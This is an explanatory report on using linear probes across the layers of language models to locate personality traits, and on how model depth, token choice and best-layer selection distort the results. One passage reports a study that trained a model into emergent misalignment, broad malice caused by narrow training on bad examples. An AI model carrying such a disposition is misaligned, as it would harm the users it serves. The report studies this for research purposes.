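# Which layers of a language model carry behavioural traits, and how the answer changes with model size

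## What does it mean to look for a trait in a layer?

In layer-wise probing, a researcher records the numbers a language model computes at each layer, or stage of processing, then trains a simple classifier to predict some property from them. Many researchers have used the technique to look for personality traits such as agreeableness and neuroticism, and for dispositions that matter to AI safety, such as a tendency to seek power. They usually report where in the model a trait appears, for example that it emerges in the early layers or shows most clearly in the final third. Understanding these results requires knowing a little about how the model is built.

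### How a token passes through the layers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It starts by replacing each token with a vector, a long list of numbers that it looks up in a table. The vector then passes through a stack of processing blocks, the layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens. The feed-forward part, usually called the MLP, then computes on the current token's vector alone. Neither part replaces the vector; each adds something to it. If $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, then

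$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

where $a_\ell$ is the attention part's contribution and $m_\ell$ the MLP's. After the last layer the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, and starts again with the longer text.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel. The stream does no computing itself. At any depth, it is the starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it by adding the negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this. A signal from layer 5 will therefore often still be present at layer 20. Attention also carries information forward from token to token, so the vector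 of a sentence's last token can hold a summary of the whole sentence, and many trait studies read only that vector.

The vector at a given layer is called an activation, and its size depends on the model. Researchers in this field often use two models from Meta's Llama 3 family because anyone can download their weights (the numbers fixed by training) and watch them run. Llama 3 8B has about eight billion weights and Llama 3 70B has about seventy billion. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the 8B model has 32 layers and a vector of 4,096 numbers, while the 70B model has 80 layers and a vector of 8,192. For every token, a researcher could therefore inspect about 131,000 numbers along the stream in the smaller model and about 655,000 in the larger one.

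### Linear probes

A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a label from a weighted sum of those numbers. For a yes-or-no label at layer $\ell$ it computes

$$p = \sigma(w_\ell \cdot h_\ell + b_\ell), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $w_\ell$ holds one weight for each number in the activation, $b_\ell$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ converts the sum into a probability. Training a probe means finding the $w_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ that best fit a set of labelled examples, without changing the language model.

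In a model whose vectors have only two numbers, two agreeable sentences might give the activations (3, 1) and (5, 4), and two disagreeable ones (1, 2) and (3, 5). Neither number alone separates the groups, because a first number of 3 occurs in both and the second numbers interleave. A probe with weights (1, −1) and a constant of 0 separates them by subtracting the second number from the first. The agreeable sentences score 2 and 1, which $\sigma$ turns into probabilities of 0.88 and 0.73. The disagreeable ones score −1 and −2, or 0.27 and 0.12. On a plot of the activations, the probe draws a straight line between the two groups, and its weights point in the direction in which sentences get more agreeable.

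A straight line cannot always separate agreeable sentences from disagreeable ones. If the agreeable sentences are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the disagreeable ones are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), the label depends entirely on whether the two signs match, but no weighted sum of the coordinates separates the groups. A linear probe therefore tests for information in a form that a weighted sum can read, and a poor score does not rule out that the layer contains the information in another form.

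The method comes from image recognition. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a separate linear classifier, or probe, to each layer of several image networks. They compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points. In ResNet-50, the probes' error fell almost continuously, from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 near the output. Since no layer can contain more information about a photograph than the photograph itself, the error fell because deeper layers arranged the information in a form that a linear classifier could use more easily.

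Alain and Bengio's probes predicted the same classes the networks had learned to output, so training had pushed the last layer towards a form that suits a linear classifier. A language model is trained to predict the next token, which doesn't push its last layer to sort sentences by agreeableness, so a trait may well be clearest in a different layer. Alain and Bengio also found that the layers of a small digit-recognition network with random weights cut the probes' error from 8% to 2% before any training. Part of what a probe can read may therefore not depend on what the network has learned.

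### What counts as a trait

In this report, a trait is a consistent tendency in what a model says or does. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) defines a trait more precisely, as the score a scoring function gives to a model's responses to a sample of inputs. The model has the trait consistently to the extent that the score stays the same when the sampling is repeated. In one experiment, the score was the percentage of yes-or-no answers that expressed hostility to LGBTQ people on a set of 100 questions, with the sampling repeated 100 times. GPT-4 had the lowest score and the narrowest spread of the three OpenAI models compared.

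Ward and colleagues define traits by behaviour and explicitly distinguish them from internal states. On a strict reading, a layer can't contain a trait, only something that predicts the behaviour or helps produce it. Researchers need labels to connect what they find in the layer to the behaviour, and most trait studies get these labels from one of two sources.

The older source is the Big Five, psychology's most widely used description of personality. Its five dimensions are openness (curiosity, a liking for new ideas), conscientiousness (diligence, respect for rules), extraversion (sociability, energy), agreeableness (trust, altruism, modesty) and neuroticism (proneness to anxiety, hostility and low mood). Psychologists measure them with questionnaires. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (Harada and Hamada, 2026) uses one of these on language models. It has 60 short statements, which human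 respondents rate on a five-point scale, and it calls neuroticism "negative emotionality" and openness "open-mindedness". Personality need not be divided into five dimensions. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) starts from more than 380 traits, taken from people's ratings of fictional characters, and finds that two broad components, social warmth and intellectual competence, account for much of the variation inside the models.

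The newer source is a collection of model-written evaluations that Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic released in 2022. *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (Miehling, Desmond and colleagues, 2024) describes it as covering 133 dimensions, from personality and politics to unsafe behaviours, each with 500 statements that match and 500 that do not. For agreeableness, "It is important to be kind" matches and "I am cold and aloof" does not. According to *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs* (Cintas, Rateike and colleagues, 2025), the language model was told to write statements that a person with the trait would endorse and other people would reject. A preference model, trained to predict human judgements, then gave each label a confidence between 0.5 and 1, such as 0.98 for the label on "I am cold and aloof".

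So the labels record a model's estimate of what an agreeable person would say, and their quality varies. Miehling and colleagues kept only the dimensions with at least 300 statements per side at a confidence of 0.85 or more, which left 70 of the 133. Cintas and colleagues, who filtered in the same way, warn that a statement on the negative side of one trait doesn't necessarily match the apparent opposite trait. For example, liberals and conservatives might all reject the same statement.

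### Recognising a trait, playing it, having it

When a probe separates agreeable from disagreeable activations at some layer, the model may have been doing any of three different things when the researcher recorded those activations.

When a trait is found in a layer's activations, the model may have been recognising the trait in someone else's words. Cintas and colleagues fed ready-made statements from the Anthropic collection to three models and kept the activations at the last token. Harada and Hamada gave their models questionnaire items along with an instruction to name the matching Big Five dimension. Experiments like these concern reading comprehension, and a model can classify "I am cold and aloof" as disagreeable while still being courteous to its users.

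The model may also have been acting out the trait because it was instructed to. In *Probing then Editing Response Personality of Large Language Models*, Ju, Shao and colleagues (2025) had 11 models answer the same questions under instructions to be agreeable, extraverted or neurotic, and trained probes to identify which instruction the model had been given. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) uses a similar method, with personality descriptions in the prompt that vary by known amounts.

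A model has a trait if it behaves that way when nobody has assigned it a personality. Miehling and colleagues measured this from models' answers when asked, with no persona in the prompt, whether each statement was something they would say. Llama 3 8B Instruct, the version trained to follow instructions, answered in the agreeable direction with an estimated probability of 0.98, in the extraverted direction with 0.71 and in the narcissistic direction with 0.29. For its successor, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the probabilities were 0.86, 0.53 and 0.44, so even closely related models can differ in their default traits.

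Most layer studies measure how a model recognises a trait or plays it, probably for a practical reason. A probe needs contrasting examples, and a researcher can easily collect hundreds of agreeable and disagreeable statements or write two opposite instructions. A single model has only one default character, so there is nothing to contrast it with. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, got round this by having three models act out 275 roles, averaging the activations for each role, and locating the ordinary, uninstructed assistant among them. It sat almost at the end of the main axis along which the roles differed, 0.03 from the edge on a scale from 0 to 1, near roles such as evaluator and consultant and far from bards and ghosts. This locates the default character as a whole but does not yet give a separate reading for agreeableness.

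Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on 300 in-character answers for each of 15 historical characters, including Darwin. The model then identified itself as the character in 98% of tests. The researchers applied a probe for truth, scaled so that the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. Falsehoods that the character would have believed rose by only 0.05. The researchers also produced a model with emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad examples makes a model broadly malicious, and its scores for falsehoods about historical atrocities rose by 0.28. The study measured beliefs rather than personality traits, so the parallel with traits is loose, but it suggests that a model can play a character convincingly while much of its internal representation stays the same.

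Conversely, some of what looks like role-play is the model's default behaviour. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) placed models in simulated stories and compared each character's choices with those the same model made without the persona. In three-quarters of the choices, the model's default was already something the persona would accept. Where the default and the persona differed, the default was more cautious.

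### Readable, used, stored

Saying that a trait is "at" a layer is ambiguous in another way. Suppose Llama 3 8B drafts a polite reply to an insulting email.

Politeness is readable at layer 16 if a probe on that layer's activations can predict, before the model writes the first word of its reply, whether the reply will be polite. The probe's success doesn't show that this signal affects the reply, because later layers might not use it.

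To show that the model uses the signal at layer 16, researchers have to change the vector there along the probe's direction, let the run continue, and see whether the reply turns curt.

A trait is stored in a model's weights, which are the same whether the model is processing a rude email or a kind one, rather than in its activations, which exist only while it processes a particular text. Politeness is stored at layer 16 if training changed that layer's weights so that restoring their earlier values would make the model less polite.

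The layer that writes a trait signal, the layers where a probe can detect it and the layers that use it can all differ, because the residual stream carries the signal forward. For example, the weights of layer 6 might write a politeness signal that a probe can find at layers 6, 16 and 25, while layers 20 to 22 turn it into soft wording. The probe could score best at layer 16 even though that layer contributed nothing to the trait.

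Published work does not always distinguish these claims. Ju and colleagues say they study how traits are encoded "within LLM parameters", but they train their probes on activations. Harada and Hamada are more careful, and they measured a gap between what a probe can read and what the model uses. When they increased the activity of neurons that respond to a chosen Big Five trait, a probe's prediction switched to that trait in more than 80% of trials for some traits. The labels the models produced changed less, by up to roughly 50%, and sometimes towards a trait other than the chosen one.

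### Relative depth

Layer numbers aren't directly comparable between models of different sizes, so researchers usually compare relative depth, which is the layer number divided by the number of layers. Layer 16 is the middle of Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers (16/32 = 0.5), but its relative depth is only 16/80 = 0.2 in Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers and whose middle is layer 40. Papers also number layers slightly differently. Cintas and colleagues count from 0 to 31, so their last layer has a relative depth of 31/32 = 0.97 instead of 1. A difference of one layer changes the relative depth by 0.03 in the 8B model and about 0.01 in the 70B model.

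The larger uncertainty is whether relative depth is the right measure. It works if a deeper model spreads the same sequence of work over more layers. But if recognising an agreeable sentence takes a fixed number of layers, a trait that becomes readable at layer 16 of the small model would also become readable near layer 16 of the large one. A plot in relative depth would then show the trait moving from 0.5 to 0.2, even though the work had not changed.

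## How is a layer sweep run, and how should its curve be read?

A layer sweep repeats one measurement at every layer of a model. Researchers plot the scores against relative depth to see where a trait appears. The shape of the curve depends on the model, the input texts, the token measured and the scoring method, so two careful researchers can study the same model and one can find an early rise while the other finds a late one.

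### Collecting and splitting the examples

A researcher looking for agreeableness in Llama 3 8B first needs two groups of texts that differ in agreeableness and in as little else as possible. These might be statements from the Anthropic collection, or answers to the same questions under two opposite instructions. The researcher runs each text through the model once and saves the residual stream after every layer, along with the vector that enters layer 1 (many papers call this vector layer 0). Cintas and colleagues used 600 texts for each trait. With that many texts and one token saved per text, the data is about 81 million numbers, which fit on a laptop.

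Some of the texts must be kept out of training and used for testing. Ju and colleagues trained their probes on 70% of the examples and tested them on the other 30%. Cross-validation makes better use of a small dataset. The researcher splits it into, say, five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats this until every part has been used for testing. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a version that accounts for contrasting pairs, because if "I trust people" is in the training set and "I don't trust people" is in the test set, the words they share can raise or lower the score for reasons unrelated to trust.

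A bad split between training and test data can even move the peak. *Character Information in Language Models* (Acharya, Rimal and colleagues, 2026) probed for facts about spelling, such as which letter occurs most often in a word. The first run randomly split examples drawn from about 100 words, so the same words appeared in training and testing. The probe on one 8B model scored a perfect 1.000 and did best at layer 2. In a second run, with 6,000 words and none shared between training and testing, it scored 0.845, compared with 0.256 for always giving the most common answer. The runs also differed in the number of examples and the spacing of the layers, so the split may not explain the whole difference. But the first probe had clearly memorised words, which is easier in early layers because the vector there still closely resembles the word's own entry in the embedding table.

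### Choosing a token

Every token has its own vector at every layer, and most sweeps reduce these to one vector per layer in one of three ways. Cintas and colleagues used the last token of each statement, and Ju and colleagues used the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts to reply. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* recorded the last prompt token, the average over the whole prompt and the average over the whole response, and found that the three gave reasonably similar directions for the same trait.

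The choice between reading the last prompt token and averaging over the text matters most in the early layers. In a chat model the last prompt token is usually a formatting marker, identical in every example, so its vector at layer 0 is identical too and no probe can beat guessing. Anything a probe finds at that token in later layers must have come from other tokens through attention, which takes some layers. An average over the text already blends the vectors for "kind", "cold" and every other word at layer 0, and a probe may do well on that alone. Acharya and colleagues saw this when they probed a word's own tokens for spelling and found about 70% of the usable signal at layer 0. A sweep that averages over a response should therefore tend to show a trait earlier than one that reads the last prompt token, even if the model does the same thing in both.

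Reading activations at the last word of a statement has its own drawback, because they may reflect that word more than the whole statement. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied how Llama 2 models represent whether a statement is true. They swapped single activations between a prompt ending in a true statement and one ending in a false statement, and checked which swaps changed the model's true-or-false answer. One influential group of activations was at the end of the statement and the punctuation mark after it. The punctuation mark was the better place to read, because the largest differences between activations at the last word sometimes reflected the word itself. For example, statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or false. Similarly, a vector taken at the end of "I am cold and aloof" may contain more information about "aloof" than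 about the sentence.

No single position suits every purpose. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compared several on Llama 3.3 70B and chose the average over tokens, because probes trained on it generalised best from one kind of falsehood to others. A researcher who wants to predict a reply before the model writes it has to use positions in the prompt.

Simple bookkeeping errors can also distort the results. Models process texts in batches, with the shorter texts padded with dummy tokens, on the right for some models and on the left for others. Acharya and colleagues at first assumed the padding was on the right, so they read the wrong token in Google's Gemma 2 models. Gemma 2 9B appeared to name a word's first letter correctly 9.8% of the time, but it scored 100% when it answered freely, one prompt at a time.

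### Fitting a probe at each layer

The researcher now fits a separate probe at every layer. For yes-or-no labels the usual choice is logistic regression, the weighted sum squeezed into a probability. If the labels are scores, such as agreeableness from 10 to 50, the probe can predict the number directly. Ridge regression does this by choosing the weights that minimise

$$\sum_i (s_i - w_\ell \cdot h_{\ell,i} - b_\ell)^2 + \lambda \lVert w_\ell \rVert^2$$

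where $s_i$ is the score of example $i$ and $\lambda$ sets a penalty on large weights. The penalty is there because an activation in Llama 3 8B has 4,096 numbers and a typical dataset has a few hundred examples. Without it, endless combinations of weights fit the training data perfectly and most of them are useless on anything new.

*Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* had Llama 3.3 70B fill in a 50-item questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, averaged the activations of characters with the same trait score, and fitted ordinary least squares to the averages. Each trait has ten items on a five-point scale, which allows only 41 different scores and so at most 41 averages. Each average has 8,192 numbers, so a good fit to these characters would be weak evidence that the method had found the trait. The paper's test on adjectives not used in the fitting is more informative.

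A third kind of probe needs no fitting at all. The difference in means is the average activation with the trait minus the average without it:

$$\theta_\ell = \mu_\ell^{+} - \mu_\ell^{-}$$

In the earlier model with two-number vectors, two agreeable sentences are at (3, 1) and (5, 4), and two disagreeable ones are at (1, 2) and (3, 5). The averages are (4, 2.5) and (2, 3.5), so the difference is (2, −1). The agreeable sentences score 5 and 6 along this direction, and the disagreeable ones score 0 and 1. Logistic regression trained for long enough without a penalty arrives at the direction (3, −2), where both agreeable sentences score 7 and both disagreeable ones score −1.

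The two methods disagree because the sentences within each group differ by (2, 3), perhaps because one is longer. Logistic regression tilts its direction until that difference no longer affects the result, which makes it a better classifier. But if length and agreeableness overlap in the model, the difference in means, (2, −1), may be the better estimate of agreeableness. Marks and Tegmark make this argument about truth. For cases where only classification matters, they restore logistic regression's tilt by multiplying the difference in means, $\theta$, by the inverse of the covariance matrix, a table of how the numbers vary together within the groups. This is linear discriminant analysis. In their tests, the uncorrected difference in means classified about as well as logistic regression.

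More powerful probes often do worse than simple ones. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compared probes for true and false statements across layers. Logistic regression and linear support vector machines were the most accurate, the difference in means was reasonable, and a small neural network was weaker. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) trained probes on 600 examples to predict whether a model would answer correctly. On factual questions, the average gap between predicted confidence and actual success was 0.22 for ridge regression, 0.35 for a neural network with one hidden layer, and 0.40 for one with two. The neural networks probably did worse because they were flexible enough to memorise such a small training set.

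### Scoring the probe

Accuracy is the share of test examples the probe classifies correctly, and it depends on where the probe puts its cut-off. In the two-number example, the difference in means scored the agreeable sentences 5 and 6 and the disagreeable ones 0 and 1. With the cut-off at 0.5, the disagreeable sentence that scored 1 is misclassified, so accuracy is 0.75. AUROC doesn't depend on the cut-off. It is the probability that a random agreeable example scores higher than a random disagreeable one. Here that is true of all four pairs, so AUROC is 1. AUROC is the safer measure when the test texts come from a different source than the training texts, because a change of source often shifts all the scores together.

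Both measures only count right and wrong orderings. V-information also takes account of how sure the probe is. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) introduced it, and Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, applied it to language data. For a layer's activations $R_\ell$ and labels $Y$,

$$I_{\mathcal V}(R_\ell \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid R_\ell)$$

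$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid R_\ell) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[R_\ell](Y)\right]$$

$\mathcal V$ is the family of probes the researcher allows, such as all linear probes, and $f[R_\ell](Y)$ is the probability a probe gives to the correct label. The second line is the average surprisal of the best probe in the family. $H_{\mathcal V}(Y)$ is the same quantity for a probe that gets an empty input and can only learn how common each label is. V-information is the amount by which access to the activation reduces average surprisal, and it is zero if the activation is unrelated to the label.

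Ethayarajh and colleagues give the example of an encrypted film review. The review still contains all its information about whether the reviewer liked the film, but an ordinary classifier can no longer use that information. A V-information curve rises when the opposite happens and information becomes usable, as Alain and Bengio saw across the layers of their image networks.

Suppose there are three equally common personalities. Guessing has a surprise of ln 3 = 1.099 nats. A probe that always gives the right personality a probability of 0.80 has a surprise of 0.223, so its V-information is 1.099 − 0.223 = 0.876. At a probability of 0.99, its V-information is 1.089. Accuracy is 100% in both cases, so V-information can keep rising after accuracy reaches its maximum. It can also fall while accuracy barely changes, because an overfitted probe gives the right answers lower probabilities before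 it starts getting them wrong.

The same calculation helps interpret the figures Ju and colleagues published for three personalities. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, average V-information stays between 1.098 and 1.100 from layer 12 to the end. Their formula uses logarithms to base 2, which would put the ceiling at 1.585, but the numbers look like nats, which would put it at 1.099. The small excess could come from estimating the empty-input term on limited data. So from layer 12 on, the probes had essentially nothing left to gain. The highest value, 1.0999 at layers 16 to 19, is too close to the others to show that personality peaks there.

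### Distances that grow with depth

Some researchers skip the probe and measure how far apart the two groups of activations are. The distance between the groups' centres is an obvious but seriously flawed measure, because in most models both the activations and the distances between them get longer with depth.

*Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) traces this to the residual stream, whose length, or norm, tends to grow whenever the layers' additions point partly the same way as the stream. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) measured growth by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma 2 2B and 4.4 in Qwen3 8B Base over the layers it analysed. The growth makes little difference to the model, because most current models rescale each vector to a standard length before a layer works on it. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) notes that a layer's computation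 in such models depends far more on the direction of its input than on its size. Raw distance therefore includes differences in length that the next layer largely removes.

Multiplying every vector in the two-number example by 10 moves the centres from 2.2 apart to 22 apart. The sentences are no easier to tell apart. A logistic probe would divide its weights by 10 and give the same probabilities as before. (A penalty on large weights breaks this equivalence, which is one reason to standardise the activations at each layer first, as Acharya and colleagues did.)

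Cintas and colleagues reported four measures of separation, which makes it possible to check how much of the distance is scale. For agreeableness in Llama 3 8B, the distance between centres went from 0.40 at layer 1 to 27.57 at layer 31, a factor of 68. The other three measures compare the gap between groups with the spread inside them, so uniform growth cancels out:

- The silhouette score takes, for each point, the average distance to the other group minus the average distance to its own, divided by the larger of the two. It rose from 0.50 to 0.79, where 1 is the maximum.
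- The Davies-Bouldin score divides the spread within the groups by the distance between them, so lower is better. It fell from 0.73 to 0.33.
- The Calinski-Harabasz score divides squared distances between groups by squared distances within them. It rose from 341 to 3,265.

The square root of the last ratio can be compared with an ordinary distance, and it grew by a factor of about 3.1. The 68-fold increase is therefore roughly a 3-fold improvement in separation multiplied by a 22-fold increase in overall scale. The agreeable and disagreeable statements do separate better at layer 31 than at layer 1, but a plot of raw distance makes the improvement look far larger, and later in the model, than it is.

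Other authors use measures with the same protection built in. Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, project the activations onto the probe's direction and compute the Fisher ratio,

$$FR(\ell) = \frac{(\mu_{pos} - \mu_{neg})^2}{\sigma_{pos}^2 + \sigma_{neg}^2}$$

which is the squared gap between the group averages over the sum of the two variances. *DPN-LE* (2026), a method for editing personality in language models, uses Cohen's d, the gap divided by a pooled standard deviation. On the same projected numbers the Fisher ratio is half of d squared, so the two would rank layers identically. Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, whose plots show activation norms climbing through Qwen2.5 7B, instead normalise the activations before projecting them.

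None of these measures replaces a probe tested on held-out data. If agreeable and disagreeable sentences differ by 1 in one activation value while another value varies by 100 for unrelated reasons, the silhouette score will be close to 0, even though a linear probe can still separate the sentences perfectly. The Fisher ratio can be misleadingly high. With thousands of activation values and only a few hundred sentences, some direction will separate almost any two groups, so the ratio means little if the researcher computes it on the same examples used to find the direction.

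### Onset, peak and plateau

Researchers then have to summarise the curve in a claim such as "agreeableness appears in the middle layers". Here is an invented curve for a 32-layer model, on a test where guessing would score 0.50.

| Layer | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 28 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative depth | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

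The peak is at layer 20. The onset depends on the threshold. If it is half of the best score's lead over guessing, the probe needs 0.71 and the onset is layer 8, a quarter of the way up. At 90% of the lead it needs 0.88 and the onset is layer 12. The plateau, taken as every layer within 0.03 of the best, runs from layer 12 to layer 28. One author could truthfully write that the trait emerges early, another that it is strongest just past the middle, and a third that it occupies the middle and upper layers. (The threshold should count from guessing. Half of the raw best score is 0.46, which a coin would beat.)

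Onset measures how much processing happens before a weighted sum can detect the trait, so it is the natural measure for testing whether a larger model takes more layers to do the same work. The plateau shows how long the trait stays readable afterwards. The peak is mainly useful for choosing where to attach a single probe. It is the least informative of the three about the model, because on a flat plateau tiny differences decide which layer scores highest. If the test had 100 items, layers 16, 20 and 24 in the table would differ by one item each, and any of them could easily score highest on a new test.

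*One Mistake, Three Layers* (2026) reports onset instead of peak partly for this reason. It also warns that an onset marks where a fixed kind of probe can recover the information, not where the information first arises. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), which swept 21 evenly spaced depths and reported onset and peak separately, shows how much the two can differ in meaning. For questions of factual recall, nine of eleven onsets came at 5% depth, the first sampled point after the start, but in nine of the eleven cases the probe at the onset layer did no better than a classifier that saw only the words of the prompt.

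Noise also distorts onsets, especially in deep models. Suppose a trait is unreadable throughout the first quarter of a model, and the researcher calls the first layer above 0.60 the onset. On 100 test items, a probe that guesses at random scores at least 0.60 about 2.8% of the time. If layers were independent, the chance of at least one false onset would be 21% in the first 8 layers of Llama 3 8B and 44% in the first 20 layers of Llama 3 70B. The usual defence, used in *One Mistake, Three Layers*, is to require several consecutive layers above the threshold. This helps less than it seems to, because neighbouring layers tend to make the same errors.

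A sweep can reveal a peak only among the layers it covers. Hoppe and colleagues leave out the first and last few layers because, they say, these deal with syntax and predicting the next token. That is sensible when the aim is to steer a model, but it means that a best layer in the middle is no evidence that the trait is clearest there.

### Picking the best of many layers

Choosing the highest point on a curve also inflates the score. Suppose a probe's true accuracy is 0.90 at every layer, so that the true curve is flat. With 100 test items the standard error is

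$$\sqrt{\frac{0.90 \times 0.10}{100}} = 0.03$$

and individual layers will routinely score 0.87 or 0.93. Reporting the best layer means reporting the luckiest one. If the layers' errors were independent, the best of 32 would on average lie 2.07 standard errors above the truth, and the best of 80 would lie 2.43 above it. That gives about 0.96 for Llama 3 8B and 0.97 for Llama 3 70B. (These figures assume a bell curve. An exact calculation, which allows for the ceiling at 1, gives 0.957 and 0.965.) Both models look better than they are, and the larger one looks about a point better than the smaller one purely because it has more layers to choose from.

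Real layers are far from independent. The stream at layer 17 is the stream at layer 16 plus one more addition, and the same 100 items test both, so an item that is confusing at one layer tends to be confusing at the other. If 80 layers varied only as much as ten independent ones, the expected best score would drop to about 0.94. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) found that scores changed so smoothly with depth that the top three candidate layers differed by less than 0.015 in every model it checked. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) found a peak at layer 30 that was statistically indistinguishable from its neighbours. But shared errors also lift the scores of several adjacent layers at once, producing a smooth bump that looks much more convincing than a single spike.

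The bias is worst when someone compares the best middle layer with the last layer, because the middle-layer score is the highest of dozens and the last-layer score is a single result. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) measured this in models of brain recordings. When the researchers chose the layer on separate validation data instead of the test data, the peak fell by 0.034 on average over 36 comparisons, and by 0.191 in one. The middle layer's apparent advantage became a disadvantage in nine of the 36 comparisons, and a real advantage remained in eleven. The size of the effect may not carry over to language models, but trait studies make the same comparison when they say that middle layers beat the last.

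The remedy is to choose the layer on one set of examples and score it on another. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* picks the layer on validation data and then uses the test data once. When there are too few examples for a three-way split, nested cross-validation serves the same purpose. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* repeats the whole layer search inside each training set, so the test examples don't affect which layer is chosen.

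Acharya and colleagues used a version that needs less compute and measured how much it changed the result. They divided their words into three groups. For each group, they chose the layer that did best on the other two and recorded its accuracy on that group, then averaged the three results. Across 16 models and eleven spelling tasks, the ordinary peak was higher than this average by between 0.001 and 0.019, depending on the task. That is about what one would expect, since with 800 examples and an accuracy of 0.90 the standard error is 0.011, and the best of 12 independent layers would exceed the true accuracy by about 0.017. As Acharya and colleagues acknowledge, the procedure doesn't fully separate selection from testing, because the probes that help choose a layer for one group have trained partly on that group. Still, 0.019 is small beside the 0.06 or 0.07 in the example with 100 items,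 and most of the difference comes from having more test items and fewer layers.

They probed 12 evenly spaced layers in every model, so deeper models did not get extra chances at a high peak score and, as expected, the gap between the peak and the held-out figure did not tend to be larger in them. But neighbouring readings are then about a twelfth of the model's depth apart, which is roughly three layers in Llama 3 8B and seven in Llama 3 70B, so the sweep cannot detect a shift in onset between the two that is smaller than that spacing. A researcher who has saved every layer can avoid this limit by comparing scores at the 12 shared depths and using the full set to locate the rise.

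## At what depth do the Big Five personality traits become readable?

Four studies have looked for the Big Five layer by layer, and their results range from the first fifth of the model to the final third. Most of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different things, and some of it is only a difference in wording. In models with six to eight billion parameters, a linear probe can usually identify which trait a prompt concerns by about a quarter of the way through the layers, and still can at the last layer.

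| Study | What the model was given | Token read | Measure | Models | Reported answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ju and colleagues | An instruction to answer with one of three named traits | Last token of the prompt | V-information of a linear probe | 11 models, 6B to 8B | Middle and upper layers |
| Cintas and colleagues | Bare statements that match a trait or don't | Last token of the statement | Distance and clustering scores | Three models, 7B to 8B | Final third |
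| Harada and Hamada | A questionnaire item to assign to one of five traits | Last token of the prompt | Accuracy of a linear probe | Four models of 7B to 8B, three of 2B to 3B | Plateau from depth 0.2 |
| *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* | An instruction to answer in keeping with an adjective | Last token of the prompt | How well a regression direction separates adjectives | Llama 3.3 70B | Middle to late layers |

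### Where probe scores rise

Ju and colleagues told each model that it was an AI assistant with the personality of agreeableness, extraversion or neuroticism, and then asked for its opinion of something, such as the Venetian island of Murano. With 1,600 topics and three personalities, they had 4,800 prompts. The linear probes had to name the personality from the last token of the prompt. (One passage in the paper mentions the final output token, but the diagram of the method and the appendix both give the last input token.)

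V-information for three equally common personalities has its ceiling at ln 3, or 1.0986 nats. The gap below it, the probe's remaining surprise, converts into the probability the probe typically gives to the right personality. In layers 4 to 7 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, for example, the gap is 1.0986 − 0.8813 = 0.2173, and $e^{-0.2173}$ is 0.80. The paper averages its results over blocks of four layers:

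| Layers | 0–3 | 4–7 | 8–11 | 12–15 | 28–31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative depth at the end of the block | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| V-information (nats) | 0.417 | 0.881 | 1.044 | 1.098 | 1.099 |
| Share of the ceiling | 38% | 80% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Typical probability of the right answer | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.95 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |

The remaining surprise also limits how often the probe can be wrong. When a probe picks the wrong personality, it has given the right one a probability of at most 0.5, so its surprise on that prompt is at least ln 2, or 0.693 nats. The average surprise in layers 4 to 7 is 0.217 nats, so the probe can be wrong on at most 31% of prompts there. In layers 8 to 11, which end at a depth of 0.38, the average surprise is 0.055 nats, so average accuracy is already at least 92%.

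The probe is at its ceiling from layer 12 on, so its scores can't be used to rank those layers. None of the 11 models exceeds 1.10 in any block, so the values are very probably in nats, whatever logarithm base the paper's formula uses.

Ju and colleagues conclude that models encode personality mainly in their middle and upper layers, where the probe is close to perfect. But the probe's performance rises much earlier. In layers 4 to 7, it was at least 79% of the ceiling for ten of the 11 models and 63% for the other, Vicuna 1.5 7B.

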